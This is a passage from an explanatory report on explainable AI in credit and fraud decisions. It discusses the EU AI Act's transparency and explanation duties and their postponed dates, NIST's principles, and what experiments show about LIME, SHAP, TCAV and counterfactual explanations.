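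The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. In the bank's case, this would help loan officers more than applicants. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

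Neither article provides a way to measure whether an explanation is clear or a system transparent enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that showing a system complies with Article 13 will be difficult without standard, reliable metrics. They recommend separate benchmarks for fields such as finance and health care. The fraud experiments suggest that even a benchmark for a whole field may be too broad, since two tests with the same analysts and retailer led to different conclusions.

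Sovrano and colleagues, who studied the 2021 proposal for the Act, add that a suitable metric should show whether an explanation lets people assess the risks to their rights, and that it should work for every type of AI system the Act covers. These aims are hard to combine, because a metric that works for every system can't depend much on what is at stake in a particular decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the same date and confirms that credit assessment counts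 as high-risk.

It is less certain whether Article 86 applies yet. It is outside the postponed sections, and the original Act set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary from another law firm, says the amendment leaves other dates unchanged. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no effect until December 2027. For now, a refused applicant in the EU has a firmer claim under the GDPR, which already applies.

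The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published four voluntary principles for explainable AI. Two of them are that an explanation should be meaningful to its intended audience and that it should accurately reflect how the system produced its output. Like the Court, NIST treats these as separate requirements and accepts that different audiences need different explanations. It also doesn't provide a general score for how meaningful an explanation is.

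### The same methods in different uses

In a well-known demonstration that Adebayo and colleagues cite, LIME helped researchers find a fault in a model, which recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In the fraud experiment, LIME raised analysts' confidence without improving their decisions. The results may differ because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, while a list of six payment features gives an experienced analyst little new information.

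TCAV did best at exposing a suspected cue in an image model, but the user has to name the concept first. A refused customer who doesn't know what the company considered can't do that. The Austrian court's expert wanted the formula in order to check the credit score, but the Court of Justice did not think a complex formula would help the customer.

SHAP has been tried in the most settings, but its value is still unclear in several. It did not improve fraud analysts' decisions, and at least one bank's business team couldn't read its charts. In the anaesthesia experiment, SHAP's effect can't be separated from the prediction's. Adebayo and colleagues did not test whether SHAP helps find faults, so their results for other attribution methods are only indirect evidence about it.

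The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested whether counterfactuals help people contest a decision, even though counterfactuals are the closest match to what the Court suggested for customers. A bank could test this by planting errors in some test files, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, and giving participants different versions of the refusal letter. It could then count how many participants noticed the error and how many disputed a correct record.
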